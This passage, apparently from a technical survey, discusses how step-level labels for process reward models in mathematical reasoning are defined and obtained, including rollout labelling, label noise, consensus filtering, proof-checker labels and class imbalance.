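Uesato and colleagues derived prefix labels from the first major mistake that annotators marked in each solution. The annotators worked with a reference solution, and they counted a step as a major mistake if its information was wrong or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct answer. The team removed about a fifth of the data, where annotators often disagreed or the problem was ambiguous. The remaining 1,560 solutions to 530 problems gave 9,856 step labels.

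Annotators do the same work for prefix labels as for first-error labels, since both follow from the position of the first error. Lightman and colleagues' point about annotation effort is therefore an objection only to judging each later step separately.

Duan and colleagues stop labelling at the first error because the correctness of a single step is ill-defined once an earlier step is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* starts from the same difficulty but concludes that the label should apply to the prefix, meaning the problem and all the steps so far. Whether a prefix contains an error is well defined at every step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the label can switch only once, and the label of the last prefix is the label of the whole solution.

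That last property lets the team train on whole-solution labels alone. Their classifier predicts an error probability *e*ₜ for each prefix, a formula combines these into one probability for the solution, and cross-entropy compares the result with the correctness of the final answer. The obvious formula is the maximum, since one faulty prefix makes the whole solution faulty. It failed. The classifier learned to give almost zero to every prefix except the last, which contains the entire solution and is enough to predict the label, and so it turned into an ORM. The team replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

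$$\hat e=\sum_t w_t\,e_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(e_t/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\alpha)}$$

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some, so the classifier's scores for the early ones still count. A small α concentrates the weight on the prefix with the highest error probability. In the shirt example, the scores convert to error probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30. Their maximum is 0.70, their weighted average is 0.58 for α = 0.2 and 0.37 for α = 1, and their plain average is 0.31.

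This classifier averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench when trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions and their final answers, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the backbone. In the same set-up, Li and Li's ranking loss reached 38.1 and cross-entropy on Math-Shepherd's step labels reached 27.8. The team then took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them faulty, and kept only a label for whether each contained an error. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the classifier scored 64.3, close to the score of a classifier trained on prefix labels for every step of the same solutions. The 64.3 is slightly inflated because the team compared values of α on ProcessBench itself. The score fell only to 62.0 when they replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with faulty ones still labelled "correct".

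They repeated the comparison on Zeng and colleagues' dataset, which covers 14 subjects. The classifier trained on whole-solution labels scored 46.0, and the one trained on labels for every step scored 49.5. On both datasets, training on the location of the error helped much less than might be expected, provided that the whole-solution labels reflected the reasoning and not just the final answer.

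### Judging every step

The case for labelling later steps is strongest for policies that correct themselves. Suppose the fifth step of the shirt solution instead reads: "Wait, the tax applies to the discounted price, so it is €3. The customer pays €33 and gets €17 back." First-error labelling gives this step no label, and prefix labelling marks it as wrong although it repairs the solution. Judging each step individually gives it a positive label.

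Developers who label every step disagree about how to label step 4. Pala and colleagues use a labelling model that checks mathematics and consistency separately. For mathematics, they check whether a step is valid "on its own", and step 4 is. Yang, He and colleagues label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it (error propagation), and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach (error cessation). Under these rules, the shirt solution with the repaired ending gets the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) defines a wrong step in nearly the same way but puts steps that reflect on the error into a separate category.

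Self-correction can also help a labeller find the error. Xie and colleagues give a language model the reasoning that follows a step and tell it to mark the step as incorrect if that reasoning repaired a flaw in the step, even when the final answer is right. The classifier has to learn to spot the flaw before it reads the repair.

Judging the later steps is harder than finding the first error. Yang, He and colleagues had people with university degrees check the step verdicts of three language models from 2024, counting a verdict as right only if both the score and the reason for it were sound. OpenAI's o1 got 96.3% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and GPT-4o 66.8%, and the team used o1.

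For some problems, a program can check the solution. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generate word problems from a graph that records which quantity depends on which. A parser then executes every equation in a model's solution. An arithmetic check alone would pass all five steps of the shirt solution, because 10% of 40 is 4. A second check tests whether the solution uses every required quantity and no irrelevant one, and it would catch step 3. The paper reports one verdict per solution for each check, but a parser that executes every equation could also label the steps after an error with almost no extra work. This works only for problems that a program generated.

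### Experiments on the labelling rule

No published experiment seems to compare all three rules on the same solutions. Yang, He and colleagues came closest. They trained one 7-billion-parameter classifier on labels from their own rules and another on the same data cut off at the first error. Cutting off leaves fewer labels, so they trained a third with enough extra solutions, also cut off, to match the number of labels in the first. Each classifier chose among *N* solutions to each of 500 MATH problems.

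| Training labels | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 78.6 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| Up to the first error, same number of labels | 77.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 78.6 |

When both methods use the same solutions, labelling every step scores about one point higher than stopping at the first error. With the same number of labels, the difference disappears. The gain therefore seems to come from having more labels, with a label after the first error about as useful as one on a new solution. Labelling the later steps saves effort if a language model reads the whole solution anyway, but saves less if people do the labelling. On the 2024 AIME, labelling every step beat both alternatives, but by at most two correct answers on only 30 problems.

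The way the team scored solutions also favours their rules. They used the classifier's score at the final step, but a classifier trained only up to the first error isn't trained to score the steps after it, including the final one. Multiplying the step scores would have suited that classifier better, but it would also have lowered the scores of solutions that recovered from an error.

A clean experiment would start with solutions that have a verdict on every step and vary only the targets after the first error, by omitting them, setting them to zero or using the verdicts. It would repeat each run several times, combine the step scores in the way that suits each labelling rule, and use two kinds of test. ProcessBench alone would not be enough because it ignores all scores after the first one below the threshold, so labels on later steps can affect its result only by changing how the network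 judges earlier steps.

### What happens to the scores after an error

With first-error labels, the scores after a mistake are extrapolations and can rise again, as they did in the flamingo example. This does little harm if the program multiplies the scores, because the low score at the error pulls down the product. It is a serious problem if the program uses only the last score, which was 0.941 for the faulty flamingo solution.

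Prefix labels reverse this advice. Each score estimates the probability that all steps so far are correct, so the last score covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores counts the early steps repeatedly. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct if the earlier ones are, and another has five steps at 95%. The first is more likely to be entirely correct, at 82% against 77%. But the products of their prefix scores are 0.33 and 0.46, so the program would choose the second. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* nevertheless multiplies the scores in best-of-N, where its classifier averaged 55.2% across three policies, compared with 50.2% for a majority vote. The paper doesn't report results for using the last score instead.

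*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares the last step's score with the product of the step scores for four policies. The last score was one point better than the product for one policy and within 0.2 points of it for the other three, although the likelihood behind that classifier would favour the product. The prompt's instruction to mark every step after an error as incorrect may explain the result, since it may have led a classifier trained on first errors to follow the prefix rule.

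The rule matters more for a policy that corrects itself. The table shows the scores an ideal classifier would give the shirt solution with each of its two endings.

| Training rule | Original ending, wrong answer | Repaired ending, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First error | 1, 1, 0, then unknown | 1, 1, 0, then unknown |
| Prefix | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Independent | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
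| Yang, He and colleagues' rules | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |

The product and the minimum are zero in every row, so they reject the repaired solution as well as the faulty one. The last score distinguishes the two solutions only in the final row. It rejects both with prefix labels and accepts both with independent labels.

Yang, He and colleagues tested existing classifiers on solutions with correct answers, some free of errors and others containing a mistake that the policy later fixed. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter classifier, which was trained on steps up to the first error, accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the self-corrected ones. The Math-Shepherd classifier, trained on prefix labels, accepted 79% and 27%, and Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93% and 59%. These differences are consistent with the labelling rules, but the classifiers also differ in their training data and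 in how readily they reject solutions in general.

Qwen's classifier accepts most self-corrected solutions, but when the team tested individual steps, about 37% of those it accepted were wrong, compared with 15% for the team's own classifier. However, the team's test labels follow the error propagation rule, so accepting the sum in step 4 counts as an error, even though other developers would defend that choice.

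The difference also affects search. Once the solution contains an error, an ideal prefix classifier scores every candidate for the next step near zero, so its scores can't distinguish the one that fixes the mistake. When Yang, He and colleagues used their classifier to choose among eight candidates at each step, 75.0% of the MATH solutions were right, compared with 73.8% with Qwen's classifier.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes a way to keep the prefix rule and still give credit for repairs. A program would turn the reasoning so far into a graph of claims and their dependencies, delete whatever the policy has retracted, and write out the remaining argument as an ordinary solution for the classifier to score. A drop in error probability from one step to the next would mean the policy had repaired something. The paper presents this as a conceptual extension and doesn't test it. The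 method would also lose the main advantage of a step classifier, which is that it can score a solution in a single pass, because the text to be scored can change whenever the policy retracts a claim.

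## Noisy labels and where step labels come from

A labelling rule determines which steps need labels but doesn't supply them. Human annotators are the most trusted source of labels but also the most expensive, so most training data for step classifiers is labelled automatically. The most common automatic method is rollout labelling, and much of the research on noisy labels tries to correct its mistakes.

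### Labelling steps with rollouts

The standard method comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. It needs only problems with known answers, and it works in four stages:

1. A language model writes several solutions to each problem.
2. For each step of a solution, a program gives the problem and the steps so far to a second model, the completer.
3. The completer writes eight continuations, each ending in a final answer.
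4. The program compares the eight answers with the known one and turns the result into a hard or a soft label.

The team labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, and trained its classifier on the hard labels.

The sampling takes a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the sampling with a binary search for the first error. Suppose an eight-step solution first goes wrong at step 7. The program samples eight continuations from step 4, and at least one reaches the right answer, so it looks for the error in the second half. At least one continuation from step 6 also succeeds, but all eight from step 7 fail, so the program labels step 7 as the first error. The search takes 24 continuations, compared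 with 64 for checking every step. For a solution with *M* steps, the number of checks grows with log *M* instead of *M*.

OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and runs new binary searches on them, building a tree of partial solutions for each problem. It prioritizes continuations that reach a wrong answer from a point where the policy usually succeeds, because a classifier should learn to catch avoidable mistakes. With the same amount of compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labelled steps, while the step-by-step method produced 200,000.

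The search assumes the checks are never wrong. If the first error is at step 3 and one continuation from step 4 happens to recover, the program moves on to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to step 3. Checking the steps in order could still have caught the error.

### Two ways for a rollout label to be wrong

A wrong step can be labeled correct because a continuation corrects the error. In the shirt problem, step 3 calculates the 10% tax on €40 instead of €30. Suppose seven of the eight continuations from that step end with €16 in change, and one recalculates the tax and reaches the correct €17. The hard label for step 3 is then 1, because only one continuation has to reach the correct answer.

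A correct step can be labelled incorrect because its continuations go wrong later. Step 2 of the same solution correctly finds a discounted price of €30. If a weak completer then taxes the original price in all eight continuations, every answer is €16 and step 2 gets the label 0. First-error labelling would train the classifier to mark a correct subtraction as a mistake, and would leave step 3, which contains the real mistake, out of the training data.

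Sampling more completions reduces one kind of labeling error and increases the other. The table assumes that the completer reaches the correct answer 10% of the time from a wrong step and 30% of the time from a right step on a hard problem.

| Continuations per step | Wrong step labelled correct | Right step labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.3% |

Wang, Li and colleagues saw this trade-off when they compared hard rollout labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. The two sets of labels agreed on 86% of the steps with four continuations per step. Agreement fell as the number of continuations grew, which the team attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. The 86% is favourable because GSM8K is easy and the completer had trained on the same problems. When the team removed those problems from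 the completer's training data, the labels became much worse.

Agreement is much lower on harder material. Xie and colleagues compared hard rollout labels from seven completers with the human labels on PRM800K's test steps, and found that they agreed on 61% to 67% of the steps, depending on the completer. Labelling every step "correct" would match about 73% of the labels in PRM800K as a whole, although the test steps may have a different mix of labels.

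*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured the noise for whole solutions by comparing rollout labels with ProcessBench's expert labels. Rollouts were wrong about the first error in 51.8% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer and in 56.2% with Llama 3.1 8B. The kind of mislabeling varied with the completer's "self-confidence", the paper's term for the share of attempts at a problem that the completer gets right. Rollouts placed the error too early mostly on problems the completer rarely solved. With the Qwen model, they placed it too late mostly on problems the completer usually solved, because it could still correct the mistake for some steps afterward.

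Classifiers trained on such labels reproduce both faults. In an example from Xie and colleagues, one classifier gave a score of 0.40 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. It gave 0.89 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37.

### Four label sources on one backbone

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of label sources is more informative when split by benchmark. The second row uses rollout labels, and the third uses labels from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Both rows cover the same 860,000 solutions, so they differ only in their labels.

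| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own) | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The classifier trained on Qwen's rollout labels was the best on GSM8K, but its F1 fell by about 54 points on the two olympiad-level sets. The classifier trained on human labels fell by at most 24 points, even though all its training problems came from MATH.

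The two classifiers trained on the same solutions fail in opposite ways. On OlympiadBench, the rollout-trained classifier passed only 41.3% of the correct solutions. Training on correct steps labelled wrong would produce this result, and rollouts can mislabel steps this way because a policy often fails on a hard problem even when it continues from a correct step. The judge-trained classifier passed 97.1% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 24.7% of the faulty ones. Rollout labels don't always make a classifier reject many correct solutions. The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's data passed 95.0% of the correct solutions on Omni-MATH but located 4.0% of the errors.

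Ranking the classifiers by best-of-8 accuracy nearly reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake. Catching these mistakes doesn't improve a classifier's best-of-8 accuracy, which depends only on the final answer. Rollout labels tend to miss them because the continuations reach the right answer too. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, and the Math-Shepherd classifier located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the PRM800K classifier.

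### The case for rollout labels as forecasts

Rollout labels are noisy only if the score is meant to measure whether a step is correct. Wang, Li and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, because they see the purpose of reasoning as reaching a well-founded result. Under this definition, a wrong step that the policy usually corrects should get a fairly high score, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer is an unbiased estimate of the step's quality.

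Some evidence supports this reading. If each score is a forecast, the last one is based on the whole solution, so it should be the best single score for choosing among solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing by the last score worked better than choosing by the product or minimum of the step scores for rollout-trained classifiers, but worse for classifiers trained on human or judge labels. Their best-of-8 averages use the product, so they probably understate how well rollout-trained classifiers can do on that test.

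Wang, Li and colleagues also report that their classifier chose better MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and to its solutions resembling those of the LLaMA-based policies being scored, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4. Luo and colleagues report a similar advantage for OmegaPRM's labels. For each of 500 MATH problems, they took a vote among 64 Gemini Pro solutions, weighting each by its score. The vote was right on 69.4% of the problems with OmegaPRM's labels, 67.6% with PRM800K's and 67.2% with no weights. All these results concern final answers, which a forecast should be good at predicting.

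The main reply is that a forecast of success depends on the policy that completes the solution. Xie and colleagues argue that whether a step is correct is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't change with the model that continues it. Suppose that after a correct first step on an olympiad problem, a strong model succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 5%. Both estimates are sound, but a classifier trained equally on both learns to predict about 48%, which is wrong for either policy. The hard labels that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on don't estimate the chance of success either, because a step is labeled 1 if even one of eight completions succeeds.

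The forecast view is therefore reasonable for search, or for choosing among solutions by the policy that produced the rollouts. It is less useful to a developer who wants to locate mistakes. For that purpose, the 16-point gap on ProcessBench between Qwen's rollout labels and human labels is a real shortfall, even if the rollouts perfectly measured the policy's chance of reaching a correct answer.

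A completer's success rate from a step best reflects whether the step is correct when the problem is neither too easy nor too hard for the completer. Ding and colleagues note that a very strong completer may recover from any mistake on an easy problem, while a weak one fails from every step of an olympiad problem, so neither gives useful labels. Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too easy or too hard for their policy.

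### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues reduced the noise by labelling each solution with two automatic methods, rollouts and the language-model judge. They kept only the solutions for which the first error was at the same step under both methods, about 40% of the 860,000.

This works because two methods that make mistakes independently rarely agree on the same wrong verdict. A ten-step solution has eleven possible verdicts, one for each step and one for "no error". Suppose each method is right half the time, their mistakes are independent, and wrong verdicts are spread evenly over the other ten options. The methods then agree on the right verdict for 25% of the solutions and on the same wrong verdict for 2.5%, so the filter keeps 27.5% of the data, and about 91% of that is correctly labeled. Real mistakes aren't independent, because both methods can miss the same subtle error, but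 the results on OlympiadBench suggest that rollouts and the judge tend to err in opposite directions.

The classifier trained on the 40% of samples that passed the filter did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The three classifiers performed about equally in best-of-8. Filtering alone did not raise F1 to 73.5, the score of Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter classifier. That classifier was trained on about 1.5 million samples that had passed the filter, which suggests that the amount of clean data also matters.

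The released 7-billion-parameter classifier scores 12 points higher on ProcessBench than the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped to train it, which scores 61.2 when it checks solutions itself. This counts against the objection by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, that labelling with a stronger language model merely distils that model's ability into a smaller one. Requiring the judge's labels to agree with rollouts evidently removed many of its mistakes. The drawback is that developers have to run both methods and then discard more than half of the labelled data.

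### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Other teams keep the noisy labels and change how the classifier learns from them. Xie and colleagues treat the two faults separately. They began with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, with eight continuations per step from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

Their first measure, the language-model check for later repairs, deals with wrong steps that pass. If a successful continuation explicitly corrects the step under examination, it counts as a failure for that step. In the shirt example, the one continuation that recalculated the tax would no longer count, and step 3 would get the label 0. This reflection check raised agreement with PRM800K's human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose much more, from 30.4 to 44.3. (The accuracies that the team lists for the four subsets imply 47.0.)

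The check can't correct the labels of right steps whose continuations fail, because a failed continuation doesn't show whether the earlier step was wrong. For these, the team relies on relabelling, which replaces a label with the classifier's score if the two differ by more than a threshold. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds of retraining. In the first round, a step labelled 0 that scores 0.8 is relabelled 0.8, while one that scores 0.25 keeps its 0. F1 reached 57.4.

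This relabelling can only correct mistakes that the classifier hasn't learned. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the classifier will reproduce the errors, its scores will match the labels and no labels will change. Xie and colleagues justify the rule by saying that little noise remains after the reflection check, so a strong disagreement between the classifier and a label is more likely to mean that the label is wrong. But about 31% of their checked labels still disagreed with the human ones, so the improvement in F1 is better evidence for the rule than their argument.

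Ding and colleagues avoid a judge altogether and rely on self-confidence. Their method differs from ordinary rollout labelling in three ways:

- It uses only problems that the completer usually solves, where the noise is lowest.
- It accepts solutions with right answers as correct throughout and samples continuations only for those with wrong answers, which saves most of the computing.
- It gives soft labels to the two steps before the apparent first error, because rollouts often place the error slightly too late. It divides these labels by the completer's self-confidence and caps them at 1, to correct for how strong the completer is.

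Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time. Half of its continuations from step 3 succeed, a quarter succeed from step 4, and none succeed from step 5. Dividing these success rates by 0.8 gives labels of about 0.63 for step 3, 0.31 for step 4 and 0 for step 5. Steps 1 and 2 get a label of 1.

With a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters and 101,000 training samples, the classifier scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding 97,000 samples from two other completers raised this to 59.1. The team reports a gain of 39.2 points, but the baseline of 19.9 is the backbone's score when prompted as a judge, not the score of a classifier trained on ordinary rollouts. Their test with consensus filtering, in which a 32-billion-parameter judge also checked the labels, is a fairer comparison. On 100,000 samples, the classifier scored 52.5 with ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 with the team's labels.

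Rollout labels also depend on the reference answers. When Ding and colleagues added synthetic mathematics problems to the training data, performance fell substantially, probably because many of the problems were unsolvable or had wrong reference answers.

*FreePRM* accepts the most label noise. It labels every step with the correctness of the final answer, so a solution that first fails at step 9 has eight good steps labelled wrong. To reduce the effect of such errors, the classifier has a third output besides "right" and "wrong", a buffer for uncertain steps, whose probability can be added to that of either label. Suppose a step labelled wrong gets 0.6 for "right", 0.1 for "wrong" and 0.3 for the buffer. The loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30 without the buffer and −log 0.4 = 0.92 with it, so a doubtful label has less effect. If the buffer always counted, the classifier could put all its probability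 there and learn nothing. Training therefore includes the buffer at random, and never at the final step, where the label is most reliable.

*FreePRM* scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, while the Qwen classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels scored 28.9, although both used the Math-Shepherd data. However, *FreePRM* scored 49.1 with 20% of the training data and only 41.7 with 40%, so differences of a few points between methods of this kind may be due to chance.

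The table compares these methods, all with Qwen2.5-Math backbones of 7 billion parameters.

| Labels and training | GSM8K F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Correct Omni-MATH solutions passed (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts, Xie and colleagues | 48.7 | 19.9 | 54.6 | 30.4 |
| With the reflection check | 67.6 | 28.5 | 55.7 | 44.3 |
| With the check and relabelling | 77.9 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 57.4 |
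| *FreePRM* | 74.2 | 40.1 | 72.6 | 53.0 |
| Ding and colleagues, 197,000 samples | 80.9 | 44.2 | 53.1 | 59.1 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 86.1 | 56.5 |
| Consensus filtering (Qwen) | 82.4 | 66.3 | 83.0 | 73.5 |

The best of these noise-tolerant methods match training on human labels on average, mainly because they do better on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the classifiers that rely on rollouts still reject 38% to 47% of correct solutions, compared with 14% for the one trained on human labels. If a completer can't solve a problem, its rollouts give little information about which steps are right, and changing the training method doesn't add any. Consensus filtering does add information, because the judge reads the step itself.

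### Agreement among weak labellers in biology

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between label sources in a subject where expert step labels hardly exist. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. A small language model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning about such questions. Each step received labels from a 32-billion-parameter judge under three prompts and from rollouts by models of three sizes, and a majority vote decided the final label.

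Two scores measure how far a label can be trusted. Self-consensus is high when the labellers agree on a step. Neighbourhood consensus is high when they agree on the 20 most similar steps in the dataset. Training can then mask unreliable labels out of the loss.

On a cell type absent from the classifier's training data, best-of-8 reached an F1 of about 64 when the classifier was trained only on the labels that scored high on both measures, about 62% of the total. Training on all the labels gave 64.0. Labels on which the labellers disagreed but the neighbours were clear did poorly alone, but improved the result when added to the reliable ones. Training on a balanced selection of 100,000 chains gave about 64.5, so careful selection made roughly 70% of the data unnecessary.

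This F1 measures final answers, so it can't show whether the classifier finds wrong steps. The judge also saw the correct final answer when it labelled the steps, which may make it lenient towards faulty reasoning that reaches that answer. All the labellers are Qwen3 models, which may share mistakes. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that a label's estimated reliability equals its chance of being right, and shared mistakes would violate that assumption.

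### Labels from proof checkers

Formal verification tools label steps without sampling or judgement. In FoVer (Kamoi et al.), a language model solves problems in a formal language, and each step is then checked with Z3, which tests logical formulas, or Isabelle, which checks proofs. Suppose the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the goal is C. A first step that derives B from A and A → B is valid. If the second step derives C from B and A → B, the solver looks for a case in which both premises hold and C is false. It finds one (B true, C false), so the step is invalid. Each step gets its own label, as in independent step labelling, and that label doesn't depend on whether a policy later succeeds.

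The team labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, and trained step classifiers on them. On ProcessBench, AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 75.9% to 85.8% with a Qwen2.5-7B backbone and from 67.4% to 77.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, although the training data contained only formal proofs and ProcessBench contains ordinary prose. These gains are relative to the same backbone before fine-tuning, which is a weak baseline. Gains in best-of-7 on four sets of mathematics problems were small, at 1.4 and 1.7 points.

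*VeriBound* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this transfer by bounding a classifier's error on new tasks in terms of its error on the verified training data, the accuracy of the verification tool and the distance between the training tasks and the new ones. Reaching an error of ε with probability 1 − δ takes on the order of *d* log(*d*/δ)/ε² labelled examples, where *d* measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. For a network with billions of weights, *d* may be so large that the bound is uninformative for a dataset of 40,000 steps.

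A model trained on exact labels can also learn a stricter standard than people apply. One solution in Kamoi and colleagues' tests harmlessly rounds 245/45 to 5.44 while finding a whole number. The backbone scored this step 1.00 before fine-tuning and 0.68 afterwards. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' Lean-trained verifier fits the same pattern, as it did worse than its human-trained counterpart on ProcessBench but better on difficult proofs.

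## Class imbalance and the choice of threshold

Even with clean labels, correct steps far outnumber wrong ones in the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions end with the right answer. A classifier trained on this mix tends to give high scores. Developers can respond by changing the loss, the training data or the threshold.

### Why correct steps dominate

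One wrong step makes a solution faulty, but the steps before it are still correct. If the first error comes at step 8 and labelling stops there, the solution adds seven "correct" labels and one "incorrect" label. A solution without errors adds only "correct" labels. Longer solutions and stronger policies therefore skew the labels further toward "correct".

Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K in two phases with very different mixes.

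| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all step labels | about 5% | about 95% |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% |

In the first phase, annotators judged several alternatives for each next step, so they saw many wrong steps even in solutions that reached the correct answer. In the second phase, they read whole solutions, nearly all of which had wrong answers.

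The class imbalance is probably greater than the 73.1% share of correct labels suggests. Annotators in the second phase stopped at the first error, so each solution from that phase adds at most one wrong step. With 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, wrong steps can make up only about a tenth of the total. Most of the 26.9% of steps not labeled correct must then be neutral. Developers usually count neutral steps as correct, so the ratio is close to nine correct steps for each wrong one. Zeng and colleagues' dataset for subjects beyond mathematics has a similar ratio, with 9.7% negative labels.

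### What cross-entropy learns from a skewed mix

A classifier trained with cross-entropy learns to predict the average label of the steps it can't tell apart. If 90% of a group of similar-looking steps are correct, the best score for all of them is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 every wrong step in the group passes. The score is accurate, and accepting the whole group misclassifies the fewest steps, but it catches none of the errors.

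The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on wrong steps by a weight *w*. If a step's true probability of being correct is *p*, the average loss at score *s* is

$$-p\log s - w(1-p)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the score that the classifier learns:

$$s=\frac{p}{p+w(1-p)}$$

With a class weight of *w* = 9, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.5, and 0.99 becomes 0.92. The weight subtracts log *w* from every logit, so the order of the steps stays the same. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted classifier gives the same verdicts as a threshold of *w*/(1 + *w*) on the unweighted one, which is 0.9 for *w* = 9. A developer can therefore get the same effect by raising the threshold of a trained classifier.

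This equivalence is exact only if the classifier learns the true probabilities. A real network has limited data and capacity, and a weight shifts more of its training towards wrong steps. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) describes the common practice of weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, and repeats a warning from Byrd and Lipton (2019) that class weights stop influencing a classifier once it separates the training examples perfectly. A large backbone that memorises its training labels is close to that state.

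*TIM-PRM* (2025) trains a verifier that uses tools to check reasoning about images. Most of the verdicts in its training data were "Correct". To keep the model from always giving that verdict, the paper applies a weight above 1 to each whole solution with at least one wrong step. The weight also multiplies the correct steps in those solutions, so it shifts the balance between right and wrong steps by less than its size suggests.

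### When the share of errors changes

A classifier's scores reflect the mix of steps in its training data. If a different policy makes more or fewer errors, the scores need a correction. Let π be the share of correct steps in training and π′ the share in use. The corrected score *s*′ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\log\frac{s}{1-s}+\log\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}-\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

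*Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) proves a formula of this kind for image classifiers, and *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) reviews the special case in which all classes are equally common in use. The formula assumes that correct steps look the same in both settings, as do wrong steps.

Suppose 90% of the training steps were correct and a step scores 0.8. Correcting for the share of correct steps changes the score to 0.51 for a weak policy with 70% correct steps, and to 0.96 for a strong policy with 98%.

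*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared PRM scores with the rate at which policies went on to reach the right answer. The scores were consistently too high, as the formula predicts, and the gap was wider for weaker policies and harder problems. Qwen's classifier was badly calibrated at first, meaning that its scores didn't match the observed rates. After further training to correct this, it was better calibrated than the two other PRMs in the comparison. Its hidden states therefore probably contained the right information, and only the scale of its scores was off.

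Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) also found in *Distributional Process Reward Models* that PRMs overestimate the chance of success. Their method uses the classifier's hidden states to turn its score into a range of plausible success rates, so a developer can act on the lower end. The method substantially improved calibration for PRMs that already ranked solutions reliably. Both studies measure the chance of a correct final answer rather than the correctness of a step, so they give only indirect evidence about where to set a threshold for finding errors.

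### From steps to whole solutions

Small error rates per step add up over a solution. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and its false alarms are independent, it flags at least one step in about a third of correct 20-step solutions (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%).

| False alarms per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
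| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

To flag only 5% of correct 20-step solutions, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in unusual solutions, so the share of flagged solutions would be smaller than in the table.

A classifier's precision, the fraction of flagged steps that are actually wrong, also depends on how common wrong steps are when it is used. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of wrong steps and 2% of correct ones. If 10% of all steps are wrong, its precision is 77%. If only 2% are wrong, as with a strong policy, its precision falls to 38%.

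### How studies set the threshold

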